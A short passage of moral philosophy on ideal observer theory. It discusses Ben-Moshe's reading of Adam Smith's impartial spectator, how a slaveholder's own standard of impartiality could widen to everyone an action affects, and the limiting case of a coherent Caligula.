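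Such revision can take people far from where they started. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* gives an example from Adam Smith's account of conscience. People learn to see themselves through the eyes of those around them. They then realise that some of these people are ignorant or have a personal stake in the matter, so they imagine a spectator who is well informed and impartial. In a society of slaveholders, this spectator may at first consider only the interests of other slaveholders. But someone who already believes that a judge should have no stake in the case can ask why slaveholders should judge slavery. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator becomes universal once "all concerned" means everyone an action affects.

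The way the slaveholder lives fails a rule he already used, so he has not certified himself. Ben-Moshe recognises that a critic will ask for a further standard to justify the impartial one. The slaveholder might also say that the rule only ever applied to disputes among free men. We can answer him if his reasons for that limit are false, such as a belief that slaves do not suffer as he does. If he has no reason and wants none, his own standards may contain nothing that would correct him. The coherent Caligula is in that position from the start, because each of his values will pass any test against the others.
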